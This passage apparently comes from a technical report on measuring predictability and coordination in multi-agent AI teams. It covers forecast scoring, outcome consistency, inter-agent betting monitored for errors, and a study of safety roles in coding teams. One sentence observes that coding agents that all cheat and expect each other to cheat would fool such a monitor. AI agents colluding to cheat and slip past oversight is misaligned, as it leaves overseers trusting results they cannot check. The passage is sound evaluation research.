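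If both agents can see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the situation alone and carry out its own part. They fail only if they pick incompatible plans. In a cooking task, hiding the recipe from one cook prevents that cook from planning this way, provided that the recipe does not leak by some other route. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tells each agent where its partner is looking only within the area the agent itself can see, so that the partner's gaze cannot reveal the hidden recipe. To check for leaks, the tester can hide the informed cook from the other cook's view. If there are two equally likely recipes, the other cook should then choose correctly only half the time.

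**Step 6.** An odd partner's behaviour should still be learnable. *CooT* used one partner that preferred to stand still and another that avoided picking up dishes. Biswas and colleagues used a more helpful one, a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. The COLE agent ignored 89 per cent of its offers, the MEP agent 76 per cent, and the HSP and FCP agents all of them. A random partner is also worth adding. Its next move cannot be forecast reliably, so a good agent should become less confident. If an agent does worse with this partner when it uses forecasts than without them, it is probably acting on guesses it should not trust.

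### Three senses of predictability

A team can be predictable to its own members, to an outside observer, or across repeated runs. Prediction can improve one kind of predictability and worsen another, so each needs its own measure.

The simplest measure of how predictable teammates are to each other is forecast accuracy, the share of an agent's forecasts about its partner that come true. Only forecasts of actions the partner has not yet begun should count. If the agent states probabilities, the tester can use the *Brier score*, the average of (c − y)², where c is the probability the agent gave to an action and y is 1 if the action happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the action happens and 0.81 if it does not, so the measure heavily penalizes overconfidence.

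How accurately agents predict their partners' choices depends heavily on the task. Yuan and colleagues' agents predicted their partner's target more than 90 per cent of the time when both had to choose the same one, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to divide the targets. Prediction had not helped them choose the same target, even though it was more accurate in that task.

An agent can also predict well but act badly. *Position* (2024) calls the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. In simple cases, some prominent open language models had literal but not functional theory of mind. A tester should therefore check whether the agent's action was a good response to its own prediction.

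**To an outside observer.** Suppose an observer gives each thing the team might do a probability Q, and the team actually does it with probability P. The KL divergence, used earlier to compare agents' beliefs, is then:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The divergence is zero when the observer has the right probabilities. The tester can estimate P from repeated runs. If the agents store beliefs about their own goals, as Pöppel and colleagues' cooks do, the tester can compare those beliefs with the observer's to see how well the observer understands the team's goals. An observer with a divergence of zero may still be unable to forecast each event, just as someone who knows that a coin is fair will wrongly predict about half of its tosses.

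*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well an outsider can forecast an unfamiliar agent's decisions. The predictor learned from bargaining and negotiation games between 13 language-model agents, then forecast the decisions of 91 agents built by students, using only public information and a few earlier games by the same agent. It did better than a large language model asked to forecast directly from the same kind of evidence. Using the internal state of a small language model that had read the dialogue reduced the error in forecasting bargaining offers by 14 per cent when 16 earlier games were available. The agents acted individually and had competing interests, but the same design would suit a cooperating team.

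Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and calculate *outcome consistency*, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Two teams that each succeed in half their runs can have very different scores. A team that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while a team that succeeds in half its runs of every task scores 0. Consistency has to be reported with the success rate because a team that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds.

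This measure also overrates erratic teams when there are few runs. With five runs per task, a team with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. A team that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding in all of eight runs. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

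### Better coordination, worse forecasts

Two cooks must fetch an onion and a plate, and they succeed if they go for different items. Without prediction, each cook independently goes for the onion 90 per cent of the time. With prediction, the first cook picks an item at random. The second watches the first cook's initial steps, guesses which item it picked with 95 per cent accuracy, and goes for the other one. An outside observer has to forecast both cooks' choices before either moves.

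| Measure | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the cooks take different jobs | 18% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a cook's best forecast of its partner | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the observer's best forecast | 81% | 47.5% |
| Divergence from the forecast that suited the old team | 0 | 1.52 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The pair now coordinates far better and succeeds more consistently, but the observer's forecasts are right much less often. If the observer learns the new frequencies, the divergence returns to zero, yet even the best forecast is right only 47.5 per cent of the time. An observer who could wait until the first cook's choice was clear would forecast the second cook's choice correctly 95 per cent of the time.

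The loss of predictability is avoidable in this case. If the first cook always fetched the onion, the pair would still take different jobs 95 per cent of the time, and an observer's forecasts would be right just as often.

### Making agents bet on each other

A tester can also collect forecasts while a system is running. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents place explicit "bets" on what the others will do next. A separate monitor then compares the bets with what the others did. An agent that is often wrong may have a poor model of the others.

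Their example is a company with three agents, including one that manages stock and one that sets prices. Before each action, every agent writes a one-sentence forecast of what each other agent will do. The stock agent wrongly expects the pricing agent to lower prices to increase demand. Before deploying the system, the company simulates many periods with surges in demand and late deliveries, and looks for repeated errors of this kind. If each agent reasons well when tested alone, the fault probably lies in their assumptions about one another.

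The example is hypothetical, and Reid and colleagues do not report testing the full proposal. They point to Cross and colleagues' agent as an implementation of the idea, but that agent scores its own hypotheses to choose its own actions. Studies by Szlatincsán and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues came closer to the proposal by comparing forecasts with what partners did, but neither tested whether a monitor could use the forecast errors to catch a failing team in time.

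A trial would face at least two problems. First, asking agents for forecasts can change the behaviour under test, as in the household tasks, where it lowered success. To avoid this, a separate copy of each agent could make the forecasts without passing them back. Second, a forecast may be wrong because the partner is hard to predict. In the example above, nobody can correctly forecast the first cook's random choice more than half the time, so the monitor needs to compare each agent's forecasts with the best anyone could have made from the same information.

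Correct forecasts don't guarantee good behaviour either, because a team of coding agents that all cheat, and all expect each other to cheat, would pass this test perfectly.

### Named roles and published specifications

Developers can also reduce the need for prediction by stating who is responsible for what. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

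The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety requirement meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, so the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared each team's choice with that of a single agent using the same model. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

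The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across five models. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
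| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the whole program and can change any file. The manager writes the specification and shares it before dividing the work. Having both was the most reliable arrangement, and in the sepsis task it also improved the worst tenth of runs. The lead alone made almost no difference to the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help in either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

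The gap between a team and a single agent was also hard to predict from the choice of model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task, at 59 points, and the smallest in the recommender task, at 3 points. Evaluations therefore need to test the team as well as a single-agent baseline.

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, and for 76 per cent of the benefit of a safety lead. They accounted for only 6 per cent of the specification's benefit, and the researchers infer that the document made agents more cautious. Because the behaviours were not assigned at random,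 these percentages do not prove that they caused the differences. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained much less.

When a team has a safety lead, the coder does not have to guess whether someone else will check the program. Assigned roles can replace inference only where one organisation can assign them, since strangers would first have to agree on the roles. A higher safety score also does not always mean a better decision, because a program that treats everyone catches every case at great expense.

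Srinivasan and colleagues did not ask any team to predict its members' actions, so their study cannot show whether roles work better than prediction. A direct test would compare the same team with forecasts, with named roles, with both and with neither. If an outside observer also forecast the members' actions in each case, the test would show whether roles make real teams easier to predict, as they do for the two cooks.
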